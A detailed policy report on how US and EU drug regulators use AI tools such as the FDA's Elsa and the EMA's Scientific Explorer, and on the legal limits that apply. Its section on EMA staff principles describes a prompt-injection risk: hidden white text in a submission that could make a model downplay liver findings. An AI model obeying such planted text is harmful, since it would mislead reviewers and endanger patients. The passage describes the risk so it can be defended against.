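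The FDA's parent department has not classified any FDA tool as high-impact. Its 2025 inventory listed nearly 450 AI uses, only two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department had presumed another 13 to be high-impact and then decided that they were not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the department appeared to be using the "principal basis" wording as a workaround. That may be unfair to some entries, but outsiders can hardly check because the published justifications are only about two sentences long.

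M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when Kupor told agencies that it takes precedence over his own memo, and it doesn't seem to have been replaced since. A company cannot sue the FDA for violating M-25-21, because it creates no rights for the public. At most, the company could cite the violation as a sign that the agency was careless.

### The EU's duty to give reasons

EU law also leaves the decision with people and institutions, namely the CHMP and the European Commission. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Meroni* (1958) bars EU institutions from handing wide discretion to outside bodies. Like the American telecom case, it was about organisations and applies to software only by analogy.

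The duty to give reasons is more useful in practice. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires reasons for every legal act, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty in the right to good administration. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice added that an institution with discretion over a technical question must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about withdrawn slimming drugs, the EU's lower court explained that, for medicines, judges check that the committee's opinion has a comprehensible link between the medical findings and the conclusion, but do not redo the science.

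A committee could use AI throughout its work and still meet this standard, provided its members can explain the link between the data and their conclusions. It would fail to meet the standard if an assessment report contained an AI-generated conclusion that no assessor could trace to the data. The duty of careful examination also covers evidence that the tool left out.

EU courts will also annul a decision because of a defect early in the process. In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because of problems with the expert group that the EMA consulted, including a conflict of interest. The experts only gave advice, and the committee and the Commission both acted after them. A company could try to make the same argument about a flawed AI analysis, though a conflict of interest is much easier to prove than an analytical flaw.

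### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 governs how EU institutions, including the EMA, handle personal data. Article 24 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for instance where EU law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. National agencies must follow a nearly identical rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

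In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that "solely" seems to give any process in which a human makes the final decision. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for how likely that person was to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could claim that it had decided nothing.

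The same reasoning would apply to a tool that rates a drug's safety for a committee that nearly always follows the rating. But these data-protection rules protect only individuals, so a pharmaceutical company cannot invoke Article 24 against the refusal of its drug. A patient whose records are in the application probably could not invoke it either, because the authorisation decides nothing about that patient personally. The rules could apply if an agency used AI to score individual trial doctors for suspected fraud and acted on the scores.

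SCHUFA is still useful to an agency drawing a boundary. The Court of Justice and OMB started from different points but arrived at similar tests. The Court's "draws strongly" and OMB's "a principal basis" both depend on how much an output influenced the result, regardless of who signed it.

### The AI Act and the medicines reform

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, but it does not list authorising medicines. Its entry on public services covers decisions about whether individuals qualify for benefits and healthcare, not decisions about drug applications. The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight areas. The Act's other route to high-risk status covers AI in products such as medical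 devices and would not normally apply to a regulator's review tool.

Even for listed uses, the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. If an agency copied this exemption into its own rules, it would exempt retrieval and summarising, the steps where the liver case disappeared.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III uses, and lawmakers appear to have settled on that date. The delay makes little difference to drug review, which those duties don't cover. Some general provisions do apply to agencies like the EMA. One, which has applied since February 2025, requires them to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, though the Commission has proposed softening this requirement.

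The EU is also replacing its main medicines laws, and Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the replacements in December 2025. The Commission's original proposal kept the existing division of labour between the EMA's committee and the Commission. The EMA has described the reform as allowing wider use of AI in regulatory decisions. This general permission does not specify which tasks must stay with people.

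### Can one company's data inform another's review?

A tool that searches every application an agency holds could find signs of liver harm in one company's file and flag them in the review of a competitor's drug. The U.S. Code limits how much a later applicant can benefit from studies it did not conduct or obtain the right to use. If the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, other companies generally cannot submit applications that rely on that drug's studies for five years, or four if they challenge a patent. New clinical studies that were essential to an approval can qualify for three years of protection. The EU protects a new medicine's data for eight years.

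These rules mainly stop a competitor from using the data to gain approval, but section 355 lets the Secretary refuse a drug based on "any other information before him with respect to such drug". This seems to cover another company's unpublished findings on the same drug. It is less clear that it covers findings on a related drug in the same class. The FDA would also have difficulty explaining such a refusal, because separate laws forbid it to disclose trade secrets.

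The FDA has said that its AI is not trained on data that companies submit. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this does not settle whether an agent must "forget" one company's data before it starts on the next application. Human reviewers cannot forget either, and the FDA benefits from their experience. But a reviewer remembers a general lesson about a class of drugs, while a search tool can retrieve the exact table from an earlier application and put it into a draft. An agency can avoid most of the problem by limiting each search to one application, but it would then miss some real signals across applications.

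### How could a company challenge a decision shaped by AI?

A complete response letter is not a final refusal. The company can resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. If the FDA then issues an order refusing approval, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and it normally ignores objections that the company did not first raise with the agency. The U.S. Code makes an exception if the company had "reasonable grounds" for not raising an objection, which could well apply if the FDA had not disclosed its use of AI.

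A company can enforce its right to a hearing in court. In August 2025 the appeals court in Washington set aside an FDA order that had denied Vanda Pharmaceuticals both a hearing and approval of its drug Hetlioz for jet lag, because the company's evidence raised genuine factual disputes. A competitor or patient group that objects to an approval must instead sue in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, and must first show that the approval harms it.

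In any of these cases, the challenger would have to show that the decision rested on an error or omission that affected the outcome. Proving that the FDA used AI would not be enough. Suppose the FDA refused to approve a drug because of its liver risk, and the AI tool had counted several patients twice. The company could prove the double counting from its own patient records, without knowing that AI was involved. If it knew about the AI, it could also argue for access to the prompts and outputs, and might be able to explain why the FDA's written reasons did not match the data.

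A challenger's greatest obstacle is probably getting evidence of how officials reached their decision. Courts presume that officials acted properly, and under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling and *Overton Park*, a challenger needs strong evidence to the contrary before it can question them. The FDA has said, in a passage quoted by Hogan Lovells, that its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and analyses. If a challenger could prove that no one had done so in a particular review, the false statement might support its request for further documents.

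In the EU, a company can ask the CHMP to re-examine a negative opinion, with a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur. After the Commission's final decision, the company has two months to seek annulment in the General Court. To challenge the scientific assessment, it has to show a manifest error, with evidence strong enough to make the assessment implausible. It may do better with a procedural argument, such as inadequate reasons or a failure to examine the evidence carefully, because judges review those more strictly.

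No reported case in the United States or the EU appears to have challenged a drug approval or refusal because the regulator used AI. This is weak evidence that the tools have caused no errors, because companies rarely sue an agency whose approval they will need again, and they may not know when a reviewer has used AI. A company also has little reason to complain when a tool overlooks a harm, as in the liver example, because the omission favours its application. The patients put at risk would have no way of knowing about the omission.

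## What may the FDA's AI tools do, and what limits has it stated?

Courts rarely see how a reviewer used AI, so the limits the FDA sets for its own staff matter most in practice. The agency has stated several since June 2025, mostly in press announcements and at conferences. Most concern data security or who is responsible, and almost none require reviewers to do a particular task without AI. Over the same period, the tools have gone from summarising text to searching the agency's files and carrying out multi-step work.

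### From CDER-GPT to Elsa 4.0

Elsa grew out of CDER-GPT, a program that the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) developed. In Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026), Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA AI policy official now at the research company Parexel, told PharmaVoice that the agency added retrieval-augmented generation to reduce hallucination. This was meant to confine the model to a defined collection of trusted information, tailored to each FDA centre.

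The FDA announced its first AI-assisted scientific review on 8 May 2025 (McKay, 2025, *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*). Jinzhong Liu, a CDER official, said the tool let him do in minutes review tasks that used to take three days. This is one official's experience, and the value of the time saved is hard to judge without knowing which tasks he meant and how he checked the results.

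On 2 June 2025 the FDA released Elsa to the whole agency as a tool for reading, writing and summarising, but some of the uses it named went further. It said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and identify high-priority inspection targets. Choosing which sites to inspect first is a selection in the sense discussed earlier, because it affects which problems the agency can find.

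The FDA then made AI agents available to all employees on 1 December 2025, as Mendez reported in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (2025). It listed "review validation" as one use for them but did not define the term. It could mean checking that the figures in a review match the application, or that the conclusions follow from the data. In either case, one AI tool could end up checking a draft that another helped write.

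The agency also invited employees to build their own agents in a two-month challenge, with demonstrations in January 2026. This makes the permitted uses harder to list, since any employee may come up with a new one. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* called the use of agents in pre-market review "a sensitive and untested frontier".

The FDA introduced Elsa 4.0 in May 2026. It listed the tool's features as custom agents, document generation, quantitative data analysis with charts, web search, dictation, conversion of scanned pages into searchable text, and better search of large document collections. It also announced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that combines more than 40 separate sources and systems for application data. The agency had begun to connect Elsa to HALO so that staff could query the data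 without uploading documents to each chat.

Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said staff once had to take their data to the tool, but now "Elsa sits on top of our data". Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* described this as more like infrastructure than a productivity tool. A reviewer who uploads four trial reports knows the answer came from those four, but with HALO the search may select the documents, and the reviewer may not know which ones it left out.

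According to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, officials told the Food and Drug Law Institute's 2026 conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, regulatory history and submissions. Fakhouri gave the example of the Office of New Drugs using Elsa to compile a history of submissions that can span years. A tool that did this well would leave reviewers more time for judgement, though they would have to rely on its account of the history.

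### Which of the limits are rules about tasks?

A rule about tasks tells a reviewer what the tool may or may not do. An assurance describes how the agency or the tool behaves, and it may be true and useful without telling the reviewer where to stop. The FDA's main statements compare as follows:

| Stated limit | Source | What it governs | Does it exclude a review task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts keep "full responsibility" for verifying information before publication or a regulatory decision | McKay, June 2025 | Who answers for the result | No, but it requires a check |
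| Experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation" | FDA, May 2026 | How staff work with Elsa | No, but it describes a check |
| Staff use the tools voluntarily | FDA, December 2025 | Whether an employee has to use them | No |
| The models do not train on staff inputs or company data | FDA, December 2025 and May 2026 | What happens to the data | No |
| HALO separates data by centre | Hogan Lovells, May 2026 | Which data a user can reach | No |
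| AI is not making regulatory decisions today | Hogan Lovells, May 2026 | The final decision | Yes, for now |

The two statements on verification come closest to a working rule. But they apply equally to every task, so a reviewer who takes them literally has to check a reformatted table as thoroughly as a summary of deaths. Reviewers with deadlines are unlikely to do that, and the FDA has not said publicly which checks matter most.

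It is also unclear what verifying "all inputs" involves. If the inputs are the reviewer's question and the files they uploaded, the reviewer in the liver example verified them and still missed the fourth case. If the inputs are everything the search could have used, the reviewer would have to read the whole application, and the tool would save little time. The FDA could mean something in between, such as checking the list of documents the search used, but that would have helped only if the missing narrative had been in a document the search never opened.

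The assurance on training covers only training. A model that is not trained on a company's data does not store the data in its weights, so it should not reproduce them in answers to other users. But a retrieval tool can use an application without training on it, and it can search any file the user has permission to open.

Permissions therefore matter more with HALO than they did when staff uploaded files one at a time. Turow reports that the FDA uses "tenant-and-persona" tools to control access across centres such as CDER and the biologics centre. Judging by the name, each centre has a separate data space, and permissions depend on a person's role. A barrier between centres would stop a food scientist from opening a drug application, but it would not separate rival companies' drug applications, because CDER holds them all. Role-based permissions could separate them, but the FDA has not said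 whether they do. Turow adds that the old systems kept some data apart because they were clumsy, and staff may now inadvertently combine data that they shouldn't.

Officials described two other technical safeguards at the conference. The FDA says the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to data sources, lets it trace where the information in an answer came from. REN Bench is an automated system that tests model outputs against the agency's own datasets. Both are useful, but a trace doesn't show a reviewer the passages the model missed, and performance on test data doesn't establish that the tool was right about a particular application.

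Only the statement about decisions, among those in the table, reserves a task for people. FDA officials told the conference that AI was not making regulatory decisions "today", but they would not rule it out for the future, so the statement describes current practice and is not a commitment. US law probably sets a firmer limit than the FDA has, since officials can delegate the power to approve drugs only to other officials. Neither the statement nor the law prevents an AI tool from influencing the reviews that officials rely on.

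### Two limits that turned out to be narrower than they sounded

Outside drug review, FDA officials had said publicly that the agency was not using AI for enforcement or external communications. But at the 2026 conference, according to Turow, officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters and untitled letters (a milder kind of notice) about promotional materials.

Both statements could be true. Staff might use AI to find doubtful claims in advertisements and then write the letters themselves. But a company that relied on the first statement would have assumed that no AI was involved in a letter accusing it of misleading promotion. "Not using AI for enforcement" covers finding, assessing and writing, but the FDA seems to have meant only some of these. A limit on AI in drug review could fail in the same way if it covered "safety conclusions" without specifying whether that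 included the search and the first draft.

Steven Musser, an associate commissioner in the FDA's food programme, described how the agency uses AI in toxicological decision-making, to help assess from published literature whether substances are more or less toxic. But he told the conference that AI does not interpret the quality or nuance of evidence. A tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for whether the three were the better studies.

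He described a weakness of the tools but did not announce a rule against asking them to weigh evidence. A reviewer who found that a newer model discussed study design quite well could reasonably conclude that his warning no longer applied. He may have meant that AI collects the papers and experts weigh them, which would be a sensible division of work.

### Is Elsa connected to the internet?

Al-Faruque's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* reported that in June 2025 the FDA considered Elsa "unlikely to be connected to the Internet". Eleven months later, the FDA announced "web search through a secure web access feature" as part of Elsa 4.0.

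The FDA says the new search lets Elsa "access refreshed secure web data in responses", but that Elsa still "is not connected to the internet". The agency did not explain in its announcement how both can be true. Elsa may search a stored copy of selected web pages that the agency updates. Or a separate service may run the search and pass the results back, so that the model itself never connects to an outside site.

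This difference affects confidentiality. A reviewer's query can stay inside the agency if the tool searches a stored copy, but some version of it may leave if the tool uses a live search service. A query that links an unapproved drug to liver failure reveals information about the drug, even if no document is sent with it.

Web search also lets Elsa draw on pages that are not part of the company's application, though retrieval was originally meant to hold the model to trusted documents. Reviewers have always consulted published literature, and a search tool can help them find it. But they need to be able to tell whether a sentence in a summary comes from the trial report or from a website, and to save the web page in case it changes. The FDA has not said whether Elsa marks which source a sentence came from or whether reviewers can turn web search off.

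The agency's "unlikely" was a forecast, so adding web search did not break a rule. But outsiders had little else to rely on, and a company that treated that forecast as a safeguard in 2025 would have been wrong by May 2026.

### Is there a permitted-use list?

An FDA spokesperson told McKay in June 2025 that employees had clear guidelines "emphasizing accountability, transparency, and the essential role of expert review". These are principles, and the spokesperson's description doesn't show whether the guidelines also specify which tasks are allowed.

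The FDA's announcements of Elsa, the agents and Elsa 4.0 do not include the guidelines or a list of permitted uses for reviewers, and no public version of either has been found. In July 2026 Fakhouri was still calling for the agency to show how it uses AI in review, which suggests that no detailed list was public then. The drug centre could still have a thorough internal list, and its reviewers might know it well.

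In November 2026, the FDA published a web hub with a section on how the agency uses AI in its work, which would be an obvious place to list what its AI tools may and may not do. The hub uses the name "Super Intelligence" for AI, which Executive Order 14434 introduced. The FDA warns that both names may appear during the transition, so anyone looking for the agency's rules has to search for both. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but the FDA does not use the term that way.

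It is also hard to tell which of the FDA's stated limits on AI a reviewer would have to obey, because the agency stated them in press releases, in replies to reporters and on conference panels. Under Makary, the FDA sometimes announced policies in journal articles and at press conferences instead of through its normal process. His successor as acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, later confirmed that Makary's informal statements were not official policy, according to PharmaVoice. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* also covered the reversal. Diamantas was not talking about Elsa, and an agency press release carries more weight than a commissioner's article. Still, the drug centre could bind its staff more reliably through its manuals, which already set out who writes and signs each review.

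### How many reviewers use the tools?

Based on internal data, the FDA said in December 2025 that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa. In April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals.

The 70% figure covers use of Elsa by all staff, including inspectors and administrators, while the 90% figure covers use of any AI tool by reviewers, so together they do not show that use rose. Neither figure is specific to CDER, which reviews most new drugs. Hogan Lovells reported in December that the device and biologics centres had the highest adoption.

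Nathan Brown, a lawyer at the firm Akin Gump, said of the 70% figure, "I don't know what that means exactly" (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach*). His complaint is fair, because a usage rate doesn't show what reviewers use AI for. If nine of a division's ten reviewers ask Elsa once a month to shorten an email, 90% use AI. The rate would be the same if those nine used Elsa to find the serious side effects in every application, even though the tool would then have a large part in the division's safety reviews.

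To judge AI's effect on reviews, an outsider would need to know how many reviews contain AI-generated text or analysis, which tasks it was used for, and how often reviewers corrected the output. A Bipartisan Policy Center study cited by PharmaVoice found that the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. That figure doesn't help much, because it counts kinds of use and doesn't measure how heavily staff rely on each one.

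High adoption also makes the tool's voluntary status less informative. At the launch, Anthony Lee, president of a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers, told McKay that many employees had only just begun training. They wanted to know whether the tool would become mandatory or replace them, and he had no answers. Formal permission to decline helps a reviewer who distrusts the tool, but it helps less if managers come to expect the speed of those who use it. There is no public evidence that they have. Because use is voluntary, one application may be reviewed with AI and another in the same division without it, and neither applicant would know.

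### Feedback that "does not make sense"

Brown also said that companies had sometimes received FDA feedback that made him wonder whether the reviewer had read or written it, "because it does not make sense", even though the decision itself might not be wrong. He advised companies to think, before the review clock starts, about how they would formally disagree.

This is weak evidence that AI wrote the feedback. Brown named no company and quoted no letter, and people write confusing letters too. The FDA was also under strain at the time, after the health department announced plans in March 2025 to cut 3,500 FDA jobs. His account does show that companies have begun to suspect AI when a letter confuses them, and that they can't find out whether AI wrote it. In June 2025, Michael Hinckle of the law firm K&L Gates had told McKay that a company could spend a lot of time and money on an issue that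 the software had made up.

Other outside experts want the FDA to explain how it tests and controls its tools. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2025) called the quality controls "murky" when the agents came out. Joe Franklin, a former FDA official now at Covington & Burling, said the agency could set an example for companies by being open about its testing. Several lawyers pointed out that the FDA had asked companies for this kind of openness. Its January 2025 draft guidance set out a seven-step process in which a company explains how it developed an AI model and assesses the risks.

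The comparison has merit, but it supports a more limited demand than critics sometimes make. Fakhouri explained at a conference in December 2025 that the draft guidance covers AI that helps produce evidence on safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to write regulatory documents. A company that drafts its summaries with AI does not have to go through the seven steps. If the FDA held itself to the same standard, it would have to account for a tool that counts liver injuries or analyses trial data, but not for one that edits a reviewer's prose. Summaries would be harder to classify because writing them can involve analysis.

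Fakhouri also sees a practical benefit in openness, because companies that knew how reviewers used AI could label their data so that both the reviewer and the tool could find them. Turow already advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing. But a company that knew exactly how the search worked could also word an awkward finding so that the search was less likely to retrieve it. The FDA could reduce that risk by publishing the tasks and the checks but not the search settings.

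### AI in the next user-fee agreement

In 2026, the FDA had a natural opportunity to make commitments on AI. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), companies pay fees that help fund drug reviews. Every five years, the agency and the industry negotiate a letter that sets out what the agency will do in return, including its review deadlines. The proposed letter for the eighth round, PDUFA VIII, came out in August 2026 and covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

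Detailed summaries of the letter list no commitment on the FDA's own use of AI. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) lists the planned guidance, studies, reports and pilots with their dates, and none concerns AI in review. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) and Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) don't mention one either. *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process*, from the Arizona trade group AZBio, names "AI into regulatory workflows" as a focus, but it gives no specific commitment and the phrase may be a loose description. The letter has a section on information technology, so it may well mention AI in passing.

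The negotiations help to explain why there is so little. In December 2025, according to minutes published by the FDA (2025), the agency proposed shortening the technology section by removing standard operations and modernisation work that was finished or under way. It noted that it was centralising its technology and that the field was changing fast. Industry negotiators wanted to keep their quarterly technology meetings with the agency, and said they hoped technology would help with the workload. The minutes do not mention AI, though the FDA had given all its staff AI agents three days before the meeting.

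At a meeting in April 2026, patient and consumer groups asked about transparency in the use of AI and whether the FDA would publish assessments of AI efficiency. The FDA's minutes (2026) contain the questions but no answer.

Some of the proposed commitments could still help. When reviewers send a company an information request late in the review, the FDA intends to describe the issue that prompted it, which would make a confusing request easier to deal with, whether a person or an AI tool drafted it. An independent contractor would also assess communications between the FDA and companies during the first review cycle, with an interim report by March 2030 and a final one by March 2032. Another contractor would look for efficiencies in the whole programme and report by March 2029, and the FDA could then adjust its fee revenue. If AI saves a lot of staff time, the efficiency report might show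 it, but it would not necessarily show whether reviewers had missed more or less than before.

The FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current programme expires at the end of September that year. Congress could add a requirement to disclose how the agency uses AI in reviews. If it does not, the next scheduled chance to add one would be the negotiation over terms for the years after 2032.

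### Who is responsible now?

Most of the people who introduced these tools have left. Makary resigned as commissioner on 12 May 2026, shortly after the release of Elsa 4.0. Walsh had left by late July, as had Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer who explained the data safeguards at the conference in May. Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice it was unclear who led and governed the agency-wide work, and that the officials now speaking publicly about AI represented individual divisions. She thought the FDA might return to a separate approach in each centre.

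On 8 September HHS, the FDA's parent department, named Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence. Seehafer, who has worked on software and AI for medical technology, is the agency's senior leader on AI and is responsible for setting strategy and priorities across its centres. The department did not say whether he also decides which review tasks AI may do. On the same day, it made Michael Davis, the acting director of CDER, the centre's permanent director. CDER's reviewers use the tools on most new drugs, so a limit on using them in those reviews would presumably need at least his support.

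The FDA's leadership is changing again. On 30 November Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would "soon take over" from Diamantas as acting commissioner, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). Brenner was previously the FDA's second-in-command. Jeff Vacirca is due to join her early in 2027 as deputy commissioner for drugs, but it is not yet clear how he will share responsibility with Davis and Seehafer.

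Brenner may not stay long either. Acting agency heads can typically serve 210 days (ABC News, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*, 2026), and in January Democrats take control of the Senate, which would have to confirm a permanent commissioner. The FDA could have several temporary leaders over the next two years. If an expectation exists only in a predecessor's announcements, each of them could change it without amending any written procedure.

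## What have the EMA and Europe's national agencies written down?

European regulators have published in one document much of what the FDA has left to announcements and conference panels. In August 2024, nine months before the FDA launched Elsa, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network of national agency heads, published guiding principles on LLMs. EMA's announcement, *Harnessing AI in medicines regulation*, addresses the principles to all staff across the European network. The 2024 text still appears to be the current version. A revision is due in the third quarter of 2027, according to *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), the workplan of the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group, which coordinates this work.

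The principles tell staff how to take care when they use an LLM. They do not bar any review task.

### Twelve recommendations to staff

Three of the recommendations concern what staff put into the tool. Staff should find out how much control their agency has over it, keep trade secrets and personal data out of prompts, and be careful when pasting text from elsewhere. What a reviewer may enter depends on the system, so a drug application that should not be entered into a public chatbot may be acceptable in a tool the agency hosts itself.

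The warning about pasted text exists because a document can contain hidden text that changes how the model behaves. This matters more in drug review than in most office work, since much of what a reviewer would paste comes from a company that wants its drug approved. A line in white type could make the model describe a drug's liver findings as mild. The European Medicines Agency advises staff to check that they trust the source of raw data, but a reviewer can't choose who wrote the application. An agency would have to strip hidden text from the files before the tool reads them.

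Five recommendations concern the output. To avoid plagiarism, staff should redraft anything that is new to them. They should consider disclosing when an LLM wrote most of a text, ask the model to confirm its answer and quote its sources, and test any code. They should also review every output for "veracity, reliability and fairness", and check it more thoroughly when the task is more critical. They judge how critical a task is by asking whether it is "straightforward and low risk or knowledge-based and sensitive".

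This lets a reviewer check some outputs more lightly than others, whereas the FDA says its experts verify everything. But some tasks are both straightforward and sensitive. For example, a request for all cases of liver injury looks like a simple search, and a reviewer could reasonably class it as low risk until a serious case turned up.

More careful checking might not have helped in the liver example either, since every quotation was accurate. Veracity and fairness are qualities of the text on the screen. Reliability is more relevant because it includes whether the model followed its instructions, but a reviewer who sees a list of three cases can't tell that the model was asked for all of them and missed some. Asking the model to confirm its answer adds little if it works from the same retrieved passages.

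The last four recommendations are to keep learning, to find training, to know whom to consult about security and data protection, and to report serious errors. Serious errors include any that could harm regulatory decision-making. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a contract dispute summary that presents criticism as support. An agency could use such reports to learn which tasks go wrong most often, though the reports would cover only the errors that staff notice.

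EMA's one-page factsheet, *4 principles for safe and responsible use of LLMs* (2024), condenses the twelve recommendations and changes two of them. A busy reviewer is more likely to have read it than the full document. Under the factsheet, staff who rely mostly on an LLM for a text should "be transparent and disclose it", whereas under the full document they need only consider doing so. The factsheet also omits the question about how critical the task is and just suggests considering extra quality control "based on risks".

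### Four recommendations to agencies

The document also advises agencies to consider defining governance for LLMs, including "permitted use cases", what to tell users about each application, training, and how to monitor risks. It advises care if agencies use their own data to improve a model. They should also consider supporting users, for example with a team that helps with important prompts or a tool that screens prompts for confidential information. The document also recommends that agencies share their experience, including problems, with each other.

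The phrase "permitted use cases" is the closest the principles come to defining what generative AI may and may not do. An agency can follow the recommendation by considering a list of permitted uses, even if it decides not to write one. Neither the EMA nor any national agency appears to have published such a list, though some may have internal ones.

There are good reasons for a document like this to stay general. It has to suit dozens of agencies with different tools, some hosted in-house and some bought from outside. The technology also changes quickly, and a list of approved tasks from August 2024 would have included little about AI agents. The same task can matter a great deal in one application and hardly at all in another. At a meeting in February 2026, regulators told companies that many questions about AI depend on context, so "very detailed rules may not be feasible", according to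 notes published by the EMA (2026).

The companies at that meeting had asked for templates, checklists and a statement of which uses of generative AI are acceptable in submissions and which are not. The regulators took no position on the request. It concerned companies' documents, not reviewers' tools, but it suggests that people who work under general principles don't always find them detailed enough.

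The main objection to the principles in drug review is that they let the person using the tool, often under a deadline, choose how to check it. The rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's teams could use similar tools on the same application and check them quite differently. Since the full text makes disclosure optional, other committee members might not know that either team had used a tool. Someone new to a disease area is also less able to judge whether a task is sensitive, and probably more likely to ask a tool for help.

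The case for flexibility is strong for a text that covers the whole network, but much weaker for a single agency with a known set of tools, because that agency can say what each tool is for. The EMA has done so for its own search engine.

### Scientific Explorer

Before starting a trial, a company can ask the EMA for scientific advice on its design, and the agency replies in a letter. These letters run to thousands of pages and are hard to search by hand, so in March 2024 the EMA launched a search engine for them called Scientific Explorer. Since March 2026 it has also covered the public assessment reports on initial marketing applications. A reviewer assessing an unusual statistical design can use it to find earlier cases where the agency discussed the same problem.

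The LLM runs mostly before anyone searches. It applies a fixed set of prompts to each document and extracts particular kinds of information for the search index. According to the EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), an FAQ, the tool uses a private version of an OpenAI model on servers within the EU. The EMA tells users to read the information in the source documents. It also says that AI does not generate new information or text "that will be considered in the procedure".

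That limit is more specific than anything in the 2024 principles, since a reviewer can tell that copying an AI-written paragraph from the tool into an assessment report would break it. It may be harder to apply to the chat function described in the *European Medicines Agency's Data Protection Notice*, which let users "chat" with selected search results. A chat answer is new text, so applying the limit depends on whether the reviewer uses the answer only to find a document or also relies on what it says. The 2026 answers do not list chat among the key features, so the EMA may have removed it or just not mentioned it.

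To test the extractions, EMA and national staff extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and scored the model against their results. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model found) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, which the EMA considers highly reliable.

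Recall matters more than precision to a reviewer, but F1 combines the two into one score. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.89 means that the model misses 11 items in 100. If everything the model returns is correct, the same score means that it misses 20 in 100. The EMA also reworded some prompts to raise their scores, and it does not say whether it then tested the final wording on fresh documents. If it did not, the scores could be slightly too high.

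The tool now has up to 400 daily users, according to *Reimagining Regulatory Operations in the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Age*, McGhee's summary of an April 2026 talk by Hilmar Hamann, who heads the EMA's information management division. The EMA did not vet the summary. Hamann said the agency had also compared the tool with the staff's hand-kept database and found the tool more accurate and more complete. That comparison is closer to the choice an agency really has. Its result doesn't conflict with the F1 scores, because experts who extract information carefully for a test can beat the model, while a database that people maintain for years between other duties accumulates gaps.

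Scientific Explorer selects information only from past advice and reports, and leaves the evidence on the new drug untouched. If it misses a precedent, the agency may treat two companies inconsistently. That would be harmful, but less so than omitting a patient with liver failure from the safety data.

### The Swedish agency's toolbox

Sweden's Medical Products Agency (MPA) has built tools that come closer to the application itself, and it shares them. Its AI@MPA toolbox has been open to EU regulators since 2024. Seamus Doyle, in *AI@MPA toolbox*, counts 24 agencies that use it, including the EMA. Doyle works in the MPA's AI unit. The main tools leave different things for the reviewer to judge:

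| Tool | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| M-RECON | Guidelines and approved products that resemble a document in the application | Whether a guideline applies to this drug |
| PICROSS | Matching passages from the official information on other medicines | Which of those medicines are fair comparisons |
| SCHEMA | Substances with a similar chemical structure | Whether the new drug is likely to share their harms |
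| REGULUS, document assistant | A summary, translation or comparison of uploaded documents | Whether it omits or distorts anything important |
| REGULUS, regulatory assistant | A written answer based on stored EU and US regulatory documents | Whether the answer is complete and fits the case |
| RADAR | An analysis of trial data without writing code | Whether it is the right analysis |

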